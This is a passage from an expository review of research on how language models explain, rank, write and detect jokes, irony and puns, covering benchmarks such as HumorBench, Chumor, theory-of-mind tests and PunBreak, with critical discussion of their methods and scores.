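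In this test GPT-4o marked explanations instead of writing them, and it was very lenient. It accepted 80% of the explanations that the native speakers had rejected, and 85% when asked to reason step by step first. On HumorBench the same model wrongly passed about 15%. The two tests differ in language and jokes, but also in what the grader has to do. HumorBench's grader looks for a stated fact, such as the double meaning of "weasel". In Chumor the grader has to work out what is missing, which it can do only if it gets the joke. A language model's verdict on a joke explanation is therefore much more reliable when a person has first written down what the answer should contain.

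He and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with ones a team member had written. Six students preferred the human explanation for 54% to 60% of the jokes and the model's for 2% to 3%. Most of the rest were ties.

GPT-4o's mistakes help explain the gap. One joke runs, "You can find GTA on Steam, so water is DNA." Steam is a shop that sells the computer game GTA, but steam is also water, and G, T and A are three of the four bases in DNA. GPT-4o wrote that the obviously wrong analogy creates an absurd effect. In another joke, a boy gets hair extensions in the first month of the lunar year and his uncle comes back to life. According to a Chinese superstition, a haircut in that month kills your uncle, so extensions should do the opposite. GPT-4o explained this joke with a made-up pun on receiving blessings.

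The first of these failures resembles what the small models did with the Tide joke. A model that can't find the second reading often describes the mismatch and calls it absurd. In terms of incongruity-resolution theory, its explanation includes the incongruity but not the resolution. Such an explanation is hard to fault because it is true of nearly every joke.

### What skill at science has to do with it

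Models that do well on HumorBench also tend to do well on tests without jokes. Narad and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The correlation between HumorBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.74. The correlation with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, was 0.65, but it rose to 0.94 when they excluded OpenAI's o-series models, which OpenAI had tuned for ARC-AGI. The researchers concluded that general reasoning ability transfers to humour.

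These correlations are less impressive than they look. Judging by the published p-values, the GPQA comparison covered nine models and the one that gave 0.94 covered six. With six models, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Newer and larger models also do better on almost every test, so almost any two benchmarks will put half a dozen models in a similar order. A larger model can store more knowledge of puzzles, science and jokes, so the correlation would appear whether models worked jokes out or had stored more joke explanations.

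The stronger evidence comes from comparing a model with itself before and after extra training. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training its V3 model further on mathematical and scientific problems. On the hard subset, V3 scored 39.6% and R1-Zero 51.2%. The extra training included no jokes, so R1-Zero must have made better use of V3's existing knowledge, perhaps by trying out a reading and dropping it when it didn't fit. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, whose reasoning training covered only mathematics and code, also improved on its base model.

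Another possible cause is that both models included their reasoning in the answer. The graders saw up to the last 1,000 tokens, several times the 200 words the models were supposed to write. A longer answer mentions more possible readings, and GPT-4o didn't penalise extra ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved with a little reasoning, from 80.4% to 83.6%, but its score fell with a larger reasoning allowance.

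Other studies found less benefit from reasoning. The distilled R1 models in the Sheffield study did no better than ordinary ones, and the smaller of the two did worst of all eight models. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with its "Thinking" version on jokes with pictures. The Thinking version scored higher at detecting dark humour (66% against 49%) but lower at completing memes (38% against 50%). These models are all small, and reasoning may help only when a model already has the knowledge to reason with.

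### Choosing the funnier caption

Hessel and colleagues' *New Yorker* benchmark has two tasks besides explanation. In matching, the model sees a cartoon and picks its caption from five. In ranking, it sees two captions for the same cartoon and picks the one people preferred. Another team later added harder pairs, such as a top-ten caption against one ranked around 1,000th, or one ranked in the 30s against one in the 300s.

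Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tried to improve a model's scores by teaching it the steps of incongruity-resolution theory. They started with Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can read images, and trained it further in three stages:

1. **Reading:** the model read 6.3 million tokens of text, mostly transcripts of podcasts about cartoon captions.
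2. **Worked examples:** it learned to imitate 5,163 step-by-step analyses, which another model had written and people had checked.
3. **Rewards:** it practised on its own and earned rewards for the right answer and the right format, with a bonus for pointing to details in the picture and for writing like a captionist.

In one worked example, a giant amoeba sits in an aeroplane seat. The analysis describes the scene, identifies the amoeba as the thing that doesn't belong, rejects four captions and chooses "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." This closely resembles a written-out version of Suls's procedure for getting a joke. The example also shows a weakness of the matching task, because a model could choose this caption just because "single-celled" goes with amoebas, without seeing that the complaint treats the amoeba as an inconsiderate passenger.

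The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the trained 72-billion-parameter model in the last row.

| | Matching | Ranking | Top 10 or 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One expert | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
| Same, after the training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |

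The trained model beat o3 by 13 points on ranking and the non-experts by more than 10. o3 was better at everything else, including matching, which depends more on making sense of the cartoon. In the last column, nobody is clearly better than chance. The expert did worse than chance, probably because a professional captionist and the voting public like different things. The expert's perfect scores may also be misleading, since someone who has followed the contest for years may remember which captions won.

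Vural's non-experts got 53% at matching, and o3 beats them. But o3 is still well behind the 94% that Liang and colleagues quote for humans from the original benchmark paper.

Vural and colleagues call the worked examples the main source of improvement. Their tests on the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, point elsewhere.

| Stages used | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 55.1 |
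| Worked examples | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Rewards | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| Worked examples and rewards | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Reading, worked examples and rewards | 59.7 | 64.4 |

Rewards alone produced most of the improvement, and adding worked examples to them changed almost nothing. The last gain in ranking came only with all three stages and one particular weighting of the rewards. When the researchers weighted accuracy, picture details and style equally, the ranking score fell from 64.4% to 59.7%, a difference of 18 pairs out of 385. If the team chose the weighting after seeing these scores, the 64.4% overstates how well the model ranks jokes.

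The experiment gives the theory limited support. Practice with feedback helped a lot, and explicit teaching about incongruity and resolution added a little. The best argument that the model learned something general is that the small version also improved on YesBut, a set of two-panel cartoons it hadn't trained on. Its score for identifying a cartoon's underlying point rose from 43% to 75%. However, Liang and colleagues got 67% from the untrained model on a similar task in a later version of YesBut, so part of the rise may come from a low starting score.

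Fettach's card game separates taste from comprehension even further, because the only right answer is the card one player happened to pick. The models match that pick 13% to 18% of the time, and other methods do not score much higher. Always choosing the most popular card matches it 19.1% of the time, and a program trained on human choices matches it 19.8% of the time. Nobody has shown that a much higher score is possible.

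Two different models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, far more often than either agreed with the human. All five chose bodily humour more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly. Grok favoured the last card on the list, and DeepSeek the third. Fettach and colleagues could predict more than a third of the picks by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini from the topic and position of the cards, without using the line the card was supposed to complete. A model that chooses this way can hardly be responding to how well the punch line fits the set-up.

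### Writing jokes

The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) introduced Vural's work to cartoonists, but the scores are for choosing captions rather than writing them. Vural and colleagues say the trained model can also write plausible captions, but they support this with examples, not measurements.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes on the same prompts, many of them news headlines, and had another model judge the jokes in pairs. To keep the judge from relying on a vague impression, they made it label each joke with terms such as wordplay or absurdity, based on Raskin and Attardo's general theory of verbal humour. They turned the wins and losses into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

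*HumorGen* (2026) gives ratings of this kind for 13 models. GPT-5 came first with 1268, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K2 with 1228. A model with only 7 billion parameters, trained specially to write jokes, came third with 1148, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1035. By the formula, GPT-5 would beat the small model about two times in three. If that is right, humour depends less on a model's size than the explanation tests suggest.

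The weak point of this ranking is its reliance on AI judges. Ajayi and Mitra found that no model judges humour reliably without special arrangements, and that some favour longer jokes or jokes by models from their own family. After they dropped the judges with these faults, Llama and Qwen judges ranked the nine models almost identically. But Fettach's results show that models can agree with each other and not with people, so agreement between two AI judges doesn't prove that either judges humour well. Ajayi and Mitra also report that their judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other on hard pairs, which is better evidence. However, they built the specially trained model and one of the two sets of prompts themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

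Ratings also don't show what is good or bad about a joke. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a joke-writing competition for computer programs, includes jokes that different models wrote from identical instructions. Given a headline about the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising is on hold because the killbots have to accept cookies before they can fire. The two readings are a massacre and a tedious website, and the EU's reputation for making rules about both AI and cookies connects them.

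Asked for a joke that included the words "hammer" and "laptop", GPT-5 wrote about someone who hears that a computer needs a clean install and lays out soap and a towel. The pun relies on two senses of "clean", and the soap supports the wrong one. But the hammer has nothing to do with the pun, and GPT-5 ended the joke by explaining that a clean install "means software, not washing".

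## Whether models track what the joke-teller means

A badly worded headline can accidentally have two clashing readings. A joke-teller wants the listener to find the second reading and to realise that the teller put it there. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, trace the general idea to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by a remark when they intend the listener to recognise what they are trying to get across.

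The words alone may not show what the speaker intends. Suppose Anna has put far too much salt in the soup, and Ben says, "Best soup you've ever made."

| The remark is | Does Ben think it's true? | Does he think Anna knows about the salt? | What does he want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Yes, he has a cold and can't taste the salt | The question doesn't occur to him | To praise her |
| A lie | No | No | Anna to believe him |
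| A joke | No | Yes | Anna to see that he means the opposite, and laugh |
| An insult | No | Yes | Anna to see that he means the opposite, and feel bad |

To tell the slip from the lie, Anna has to work out what Ben believes about the soup. To tell the lie from the joke, she has to work out his belief about what she knows, which psychologists call a second-order belief. The joke and the insult differ only in how he wants her to feel. Psychologists call the ability to make such inferences theory of mind.

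### Telling a joke from a lie

Psychologists have a way to isolate the second-order belief. Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg (2003), in *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?*, told young people four stories in which a child skips a chore, an adult finds out, and the child claims to have done it. The claim is a lie in the two stories where the child doesn't know that the adult has found out, and a joke in the two where the child does. The experimenters read the claim in a neutral voice and asked whether the child was "lying or just kidding".

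The 39 participants had Williams syndrome, Prader–Willi syndrome or an intellectual disability of unknown cause. Thirty-five got both lie stories right, but only four got both joke stories right. Most called every false claim a lie. This is also the usual mistake of younger children without these conditions, who learn to tell jokes from lies between the ages of about five and eight. Twenty-two of the 39 could usually say correctly whether the child in the story knew what the adult knew, but they didn't use this to classify the remark.

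A participant who calls every story a lie gets half the stories right, so the share of correct answers can make them look partly competent. The number of lie and joke pairs in which a participant gets both stories right is much more informative, and this is also true for language models.

### The first tests on language models

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models with 374 people on seven kinds of multiple-choice question. In one irony question, two children fight in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options include the correct reading, that he doesn't want to listen to the arguments, and the literal one, that he enjoys them.

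The largest models came close to people on some tasks but did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break the ordinary rules of conversation, such as a deliberate change of subject. When the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was wrong, it mostly chose the literal reading. It picked the right punch line 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One item was the joke about cutting a cake into four pieces for someone on a diet, but with a pie. But the humour questions test whether a model can recognise a joke's resolution, not whether it understands what a speaker meant.

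Hu and colleagues ran two further experiments to examine what the models were relying on. When they removed the story and left only the remark, performance on irony fell the most for both models and people, so the models were using the situation. But the models still did reasonably well on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the words or sentences of the stories, which kept the vocabulary but removed much of the information about who knew what. The models may therefore have needed little more than words such as "fighting" near a cheerful remark.

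*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with a total of 1,907 people. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, and Llama 2 made mistakes on both kinds.

The results reversed for faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 scored well below people, GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, and Llama 2 beat people with a nearly perfect score.

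Strachan and colleagues found that both the failure and the success were misleading. The GPT models correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt, but they usually answered that the story didn't specify whether Lisa knew. That was strictly true, though a person in the room would assume she didn't. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

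They then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that the speaker did know, or gave no hint. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. With no hint, it answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Llama 2 gave similar answers whether the remark implied knowledge or gave no hint, and in every story it answered that someone had said something they shouldn't have. Its near-perfect score on the original test came from a shortcut, since the right answer to that test's key question is always that the speaker didn't know.

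The scoring method also affects results. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports faux pas scores of 92% for GPT-4, 80% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for adults without autism. GPT-3.5 scored far higher here than in Strachan's study, probably because this test gives several points per story, while Strachan and colleagues counted only the question about the speaker's knowledge. A model can earn many of the points in the 2026 test by noticing that a remark was rude.

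### Retests since 2025

*(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) added 25 new irony scenarios to Hu's 25 and included a second version of each in which the speaker means the same remark sincerely. In one ironic scenario, a teacher calls a new pupil who failed the entrance exam "really sharp". Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, assigned a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the pupil is smart. On the test scenarios, it assigned the right reading an average probability of 0.95 when the remark was sincere and 0.48 when it was ironic.

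The researchers improved on this by having the model first judge which strategy the speaker was using. Let u be the remark, c the situation, m a possible meaning and r the strategy, either literal or ironic. Then

P(m | c, u) = Σᵣ P(m | c, u, r) · P(r | c, u).

For the teacher's remark, the ironic term supports "not very clever", so the reading depends on how much weight that term gets. The best version gives all the weight to the strategy to which the model assigns the higher probability. The probability of the correct reading rose above 0.8 for ironic remarks but fell to 0.77 for sincere ones. The model had become more likely to classify any remark as ironic, and it gave sincere remarks only a 0.55 probability of being sincere.

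*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) shows a similar trade-off. Adding an account of Grice's theory to the prompt raised three models' accuracy on irony from 55%, 47% and 40% to 73%, 70% and 55%, but lowered their accuracy on questions about deceit by 2, 11 and 10 percentage points. One possible reason is that Grice's theory describes speakers who want the listener to recognize their intentions, which liars don't want. If so, some of the improvement on irony came from the same change that made the models worse on deceit.

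Larger models do much better. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of question, among them sarcasm, lies, white lies, jokes and faux pas. Most scores on these non-literal tasks fell between 80% and 95%. For comparison, two trained annotators agreed on the answer to 99% of the sarcasm questions, 98% of the joke questions, 96% of the lie questions and 93% of the faux pas questions.

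These scores probably overstate the models' ability. GPT-5.1 drafted most of the items and their answers, and the team revised or dropped items where its answer differed from the annotators'. The lie stories and joke stories also weren't matched pairs, so a model could often recognise the kind of story from its style. A high sarcasm score doesn't show how the model would classify the same remark from a speaker who hoped to be believed.

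GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a simpler task, judging whether a character knows about something based on whether they have seen it, which is part of what separates the child's joke from the child's lie. Yet it scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children master later. Tong and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language.

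Newer models did better on a different test. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include an experiment in which models estimated where a character believes an object is. Human adults who know the object's real location tend to credit the character with some of that knowledge. GPT-5 showed no such bias and answered almost perfectly, while GPT-4o gave the right container only 43% of the time in one condition. This result may conflict less with Tong's than it appears to, because Tong's models had to answer with a letter and no written reasoning, whereas GPT-5 could reason first. Perhaps newer models can work out what a character knows but don't always do so when they answer immediately.

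### Explaining laughter without the context

The tests so far use short stories that contain everything a reader needs, but jokes in conversation often rely on things outside the transcript. In *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026) had GPT-4o mini explain why audiences laughed at lines from TED talks and sitcoms. They gave the model the preceding lines and the supposed punch line, and told it that people had laughed. The researchers checked 31 explanations and rejected 14.

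In seven of these, the transcript lacked background that the audience had. For example, Nagin Cox describes a working day that starts later and later, then says "hence the Mars watch", but the transcript contains no explanation of the watch. Five more jokes depended on something the audience could see. One speaker asks people to answer quickly and says "ready black", and the audience laughs at the word "red". They were probably looking at a slide, but GPT-4o mini still produced an explanation. The model could have supplied the missing facts in only the last two rejected answers. In one, some engineers called the days when they had to invent something quickly "FedEx days", and the model called the name clever without mentioning overnight delivery.

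The researchers then rewrote the prompt to make the model label the text as sufficient or insufficient before explaining anything. They accepted its outputs for 27 of the same 31 cases. In the other four, the model still failed to identify that some context or image was missing.

This looks mostly like a habit of always answering. Given the same transcripts, the same model could usually identify what was missing once it had to consider that question. The first prompt had included instructions not to invent facts and to mention any missing context, but it had asked for an explanation of the joke. Models also invent explanations for jokes that don't work, which may reflect the same habit. In Strachan's study, GPT-4 showed the opposite habit, withholding a conclusion that it reached easily when the wording was different.

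The improvement from 17 to 27 is less certain than it looks, because Arnett and colleagues designed the second prompt around mistakes on these 31 cases and then tested it on the same cases. An answer that the joke can't be explained could also now count as correct. That is the right answer for the Mars watch, but the change means the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

The study also provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o mini represents the speaker's mind. To show that it doesn't, we would need cases where the model mistakes a joke for a sincere remark even though the transcript is complete, and the researchers report no such category. Spotting a gap in the transcript wouldn't show that it does, because a reader can tell from the text alone that "the Mars watch" refers to a watch nobody has mentioned.

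### Whether cues are enough

Katsos and Kissine argue that people often don't need to represent a speaker's mind either. They point out that irony is a relation between what someone said and what they meant, and that it doesn't dictate how a listener gets from one to the other. In their example, a teenager rolls their eyes at a parent and says, "Nice T-shirt." The parent could simply have learned that eye-rolling reverses a compliment. The experiments Katsos and Kissine review suggest that whether people reason about the speaker's mind depends on the situation and on the listener's age and neurotype.

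Written stories have cues of this kind too, such as praise straight after a description of something awful. Hu and colleagues considered that their models might rely on such cues alone, or might learn to represent beliefs and desires because doing so helps them predict text about people. Their results fit both explanations. The method of Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gives the cue explanation some support, because it produces ironic readings without representing why the speaker is being ironic. But the method still has to determine whether the speaker is being ironic, and it made errors at this step on sincere remarks.

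The speaker's identity can also serve as a cue to intent. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes a test in which the joke stays the same, the identities of speaker and listener change, and the model judges whether the intent is benign or malicious. Some of the jokes target a group that neither person belongs to. If the model's judgment of such a joke changes when the speaker and listener swap roles, the model is inferring intent from a stereotype.

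The cue account has trouble explaining the example of Ben's soup. The salt, the compliment and the company are the same whether he is lying or joking, and only his belief about Anna's knowledge differs. A test that separates the two explanations would therefore use pairs of stories with identical remarks, changing only whether the speaker knows that the listener has found out the truth. The psychologists' materials nearly provide this. *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* describes a set of 15 stories, eight with lies and seven with jokes, in which someone breaks a rule and then either knows or doesn't know that a witness saw it.

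A version of the test for language models should add a misleading cue, such as a grin, to half of the stories of each kind, regardless of what the speaker knows. A model that relies on the grin will give the same answer to both stories in a pair, so it will get half of the stories right but no complete pairs. A model that uses the speaker's knowledge should get both right with or without the grin. The stories should also convey the speaker's knowledge in varied ways, such as a reflection in a window or footsteps in the hall, so that a phrase like "he saw her watching" doesn't become a cue for jokes.

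Strachan's three-version stories come close to this design, and GPT-4 did well on them. But the researchers conveyed the speaker's knowledge by changing the remark itself, so GPT-4 could have responded to the new wording rather than to what the speaker knew.

Asking about the beliefs directly would also help. *TactfulToM* (2025) does this for white lies, with questions about who knows the truth and what the liar thinks the other person believes. A model that answers those questions correctly but still calls the joke a lie would be making the same mistake as many of Sullivan's participants. A model that gets the beliefs wrong but classifies the remarks correctly would probably be relying on a cue the test's designers missed.

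## Puns altered so that they no longer work

Changing "kleptomaniacs" to "librarians" removes the joke, so it should also change a model's answer. Researchers have since made similar changes to hundreds of puns. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" works because "a joke" can mean either something a comedian tells or a failure. Replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" keeps much the same message but removes the pun.

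In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) built two tests on this idea. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, had to answer whether short texts contained a pun. The researchers tried several prompts, and most models did best when they also had to name the pun word and the alternative word. The results below come from each model's best prompt unless stated otherwise.

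### Familiar templates

Most earlier tests of pun detection used texts from a 2017 competition. Zangari and Marcuzzo corrected an already refined version of those texts and called the result PunEval. With a suitable prompt, every model judged at least 79% of PunEval's test texts correctly, and GPT-4o reached 92%.

Many of these puns follow stock patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." The researchers picked out six patterns and found them in 173 of the test texts. All but two of those texts are puns, so a program could label them almost perfectly by spotting the pattern.

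The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to detect puns using part of PunEval. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed puns and false alarms, was 92.5% on PunEval's test texts but only 64% and 66% on two collections that pair each pun with a rewritten version that isn't a pun. Half the texts in those collections are puns, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 67%, which means that what RoBERTa learned from PunEval didn't carry over to them.

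Zangari and Marcuzzo built PunnyPattern to find out whether larger models also rely on the patterns. For each of the six patterns, it has 100 puns and 100 sentences that use the same pattern without a pun, 1,200 texts in all. The two comedian sentences come from this dataset.

On PunnyPattern, Gemini 2.0 had a precision of 66.7% and a recall of 91.6%. Precision is the share of the texts a model calls puns that really are puns, and recall is the share of real puns that it finds. Neither figure states how often a pattern fooled the model, but we can work it out:

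1. Gemini found 91.6% of the 600 puns, or about 550.
2. These made up 66.7% of all the texts it called puns, so it called about 550 / 0.667 ≈ 824 texts puns.
3. The remaining 274 were not puns, and 274 / 600 ≈ 46%.

So Gemini misclassified about 46% of the non-puns as puns. Its accuracy of 72.3% implies 47%, and the difference probably arises because the published figures are averages over the six patterns. On PunEval, the same calculation gives 17%. For GPT-4o, the share of non-puns misclassified as puns rose from about 2% on PunEval to between 22% and 25% on PunnyPattern.

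Models gave many false alarms on the patterns "Old … never die", "I used to … but" and "Doctor, Doctor", but judged sentences that begin "When the" fairly reliably. Some of the false alarms may be defensible. GPT-4o wrote the non-puns and the researchers checked them, but one of the sample non-puns in GPT-4o's instructions was "Old squirrels never die, they just go crazy!" A reader who expects "nuts" could easily find a joke there.

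### Four ways to break a pun

The second test, PunBreak, uses 200 puns, half based on words that sound alike and half on words with the same spelling. Zangari and Marcuzzo replaced the pun word in four ways. One of the original puns is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on".

| Replacement | New ending | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the pun word | "to wyvern" | the mythical beast, but not the sound of "drag on" |
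| Synonym of the alternative word | "to prolong" | the idea of length, but no beast |
| Similar-sounding nonsense | "to brag gone" | the sound of "drag on", but no beast |
| Random word | "to tick" | neither |

The researchers added 100 random sentences as a control, for 1,100 texts in all. The next table gives the percentage of each kind of text that four of the models called puns.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 |
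|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pun | 92.8 | 90.5 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Similar-sounding nonsense | 67.5 | 76.7 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Synonym of the pun word | 62.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Random word | 42.5 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 78.5 |
| Synonym of the alternative word | 41.3 | 48.5 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
| Random sentence | 1.0 | 6.0 | 15.3 | 10.7 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sound-alike versions and 59% of the versions with a synonym of the alternative word. All seven models got more than 80% of the random sentences right.

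These figures do not show that the models ignore double meanings. GPT-4o called 93% of the original sentences puns but only 41% of those altered to use a synonym of the alternative word, so its answer often depended on the one word that had changed. For the 41%, the rest of the sentence was enough for it to answer "yes". Gemini's answers changed much less often.

Some of the four replacements are better tests than others. "Brag gone" still sounds like "drag on", so a generous reader may recognize the original joke and count the altered version as a bad pun. The same is true of another item, which changes "Tom's stock answer" to "Tom's stork answer". Readers are much less likely to recognize the original joke in the versions with "prolong" and "tick", so errors on those are better evidence that a model is not checking for two meanings.

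The prompt also made a large difference. When GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 17% of the altered puns on average. Adding a definition of puns and six examples raised this to 23%, and requiring it to name the pun word and the alternative word raised it to 47%. GPT-4o could therefore apply the test for a pun much better than it did by default.

### Explanations of puns that aren't there

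A model that calls a broken pun a pun has to make up a justification. Zangari and Marcuzzo sampled 80 of these mistakes from each of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, and hired five native English speakers to identify the faults in the explanations. An explanation could have several faults.

| Fault | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text doesn't support one of the senses | 66 | 49 | 50 |
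| The two words don't sound or look alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the sense given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two senses are nearly the same | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One model explained "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern" as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", which means to shrivel. The model defined both words correctly, but nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling, and the two words hardly sound alike. In another item, the researchers replaced "precipitous" in a remark about rock climbing with "preset-pit-toes", which Llama explained as meaning ready to spring into action.

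In some of the other mistakes, the model identified the original joke and was wrong only in treating the altered sentence as if it still worked. "If a dog was computer literate, would his bark be worse than his octet?" comes from a joke about a byte. DeepSeek-R1 gave "octet" as the pun word and "bite" as the alternative word. This makes sense only through the missing word "byte", which means the same as "octet" and sounds like "bite". Similarly, GPT-4o linked "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" to "the wurst".

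GPT-4o mini's explanations of audience laughter had a similar fault, but the transcripts were incomplete. On PunBreak, we can be more confident that the fault lies in the explanation, because the researchers removed the pun themselves.

### What people would say about the same sentences

Nobody measured how often people call PunBreak's altered sentences puns. The five annotators saw only sentences that a model had already misjudged. Their guidelines described the sentences as non-puns and asked them to help evaluate how wrong the AI's answers were, which may have discouraged them from agreeing with the model.

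Even so, the annotators sometimes found a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo print six examples with the annotators' ratings, from 0 for no pun to 5 for a very effective one, and three of the six were rated above 0. The highest rating, a 2, went to "Why are frogs so happy? They eat whatever feather them", where "feather" replaces "bugs". The researchers had tried to avoid accidental puns and added questions to detect any that remained, but they left the answers to these questions out of their analysis because the annotators disagreed too much. Agreement on the pilot questions was also only moderate, with a kappa of 0.41 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

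The models may also have used a looser standard for puns than the researchers did. Zangari and Marcuzzo designed their prompts for Llama 3.1 and used them for every model. The prompts included three examples of non-puns, two proverbs and a *Star Trek* joke, and none of them was a pun with its key word replaced. Given these examples, a reasonable interpretation of the task was to separate wordplay from ordinary sayings and to count a clumsy attempt at wordplay as a pun.

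These problems make the exact error rates unreliable, especially for the sound-alike versions. But it is hard to believe that people would find puns in about 40% of the sentences that end like "tend to tick", as GPT-4o did, or in nearly 80%, as Gemini 2.0 did. The comparisons between prompts are also reliable, because the sentences and their labels were the same each time.

### Newer models and picture puns

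Developers have since replaced all seven models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of PunBreak on the models of late 2026. Newer models are better at solving wordplay. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scores between 84% and 86% on puzzles about wordplay, riddles and rhymes. But every puzzle has an answer, so a high score does not show that a model can recognise when there is no answer.

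The closest thing to a retest is *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which used puns with pictures to test 11 models that can read images, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of its 445 puns, two pears hold hands like a couple above the caption "We make a great pear." Each pun has two broken versions. One states the hidden meaning outright in the caption, "We make a great romantic couple." The other replaces the object in both picture and caption, so that two bananas hold hands above "We make a great banana." Three graduate students checked the items, and their agreement (a kappa of 0.78) was much better than the agreement on PunBreak.

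The table gives percentages for the sound-alike puns and their broken versions. In one condition the models only judged whether an item was a pun, and in the other they also had to explain it.

| | Non-puns rejected, verdict only | Non-puns rejected, with explanation | Puns found, verdict only | Puns found, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 78.6 | 93.3 | 84.0 |
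| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.8 | 68.6 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.4 | 35.3 | 97.4 | 96.9 |

When it had to explain its answers, GPT-5.1 rejected nine in ten of the broken puns but also missed one in five of the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though newer than GPT-4o, both accepted more of the broken puns.

Xu and colleagues conclude that explaining a pun grounds a model's judgment in evidence. That may be true, but the prompt that asked for an explanation also defined a picture pun and required the pun word to appear in the caption. The plain prompt had no definition, and without one it isn't obviously wrong to call two bananas in love a visual pun. The outright captions are debatable too, because only the caption changes. The picture still shows pears as a pair, so a viewer could find the pun from the picture alone.

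But some of the explanations were plainly false. For a picture of two bananas hugging above the caption "You are my banana mate", Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "banana" sounds like "soul". Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained "I'm your biggest lamp in the room" by saying that "lamp" sounds like it is substituting for "fan".

Xu and colleagues changed this behaviour by training Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B on real and broken picture puns. Its rejection rate for broken sound-alike puns rose from 21% to 95%, while the share of real ones it identified fell from 94% to 73%. They used the same two methods to make the broken puns for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to recognise what those methods produce. With their prompt listing checks to make before answering, Claude's rejection rate rose from 35% to 50%, but the prompt included warnings about mistakes that models had made on these same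 items, including the one about "banana" and "soul".

### Templates, repairs and agreeableness

Familiar templates clearly contribute, since every model raised more false alarms on PunnyPattern. But the six patterns explain little of the failure on PunBreak, because only about 19 of its 200 original puns use one of them, judging by the researchers' counts. Models may have learned a broader idea of what a pun looks like, such as a short sentence with an odd word at the end.

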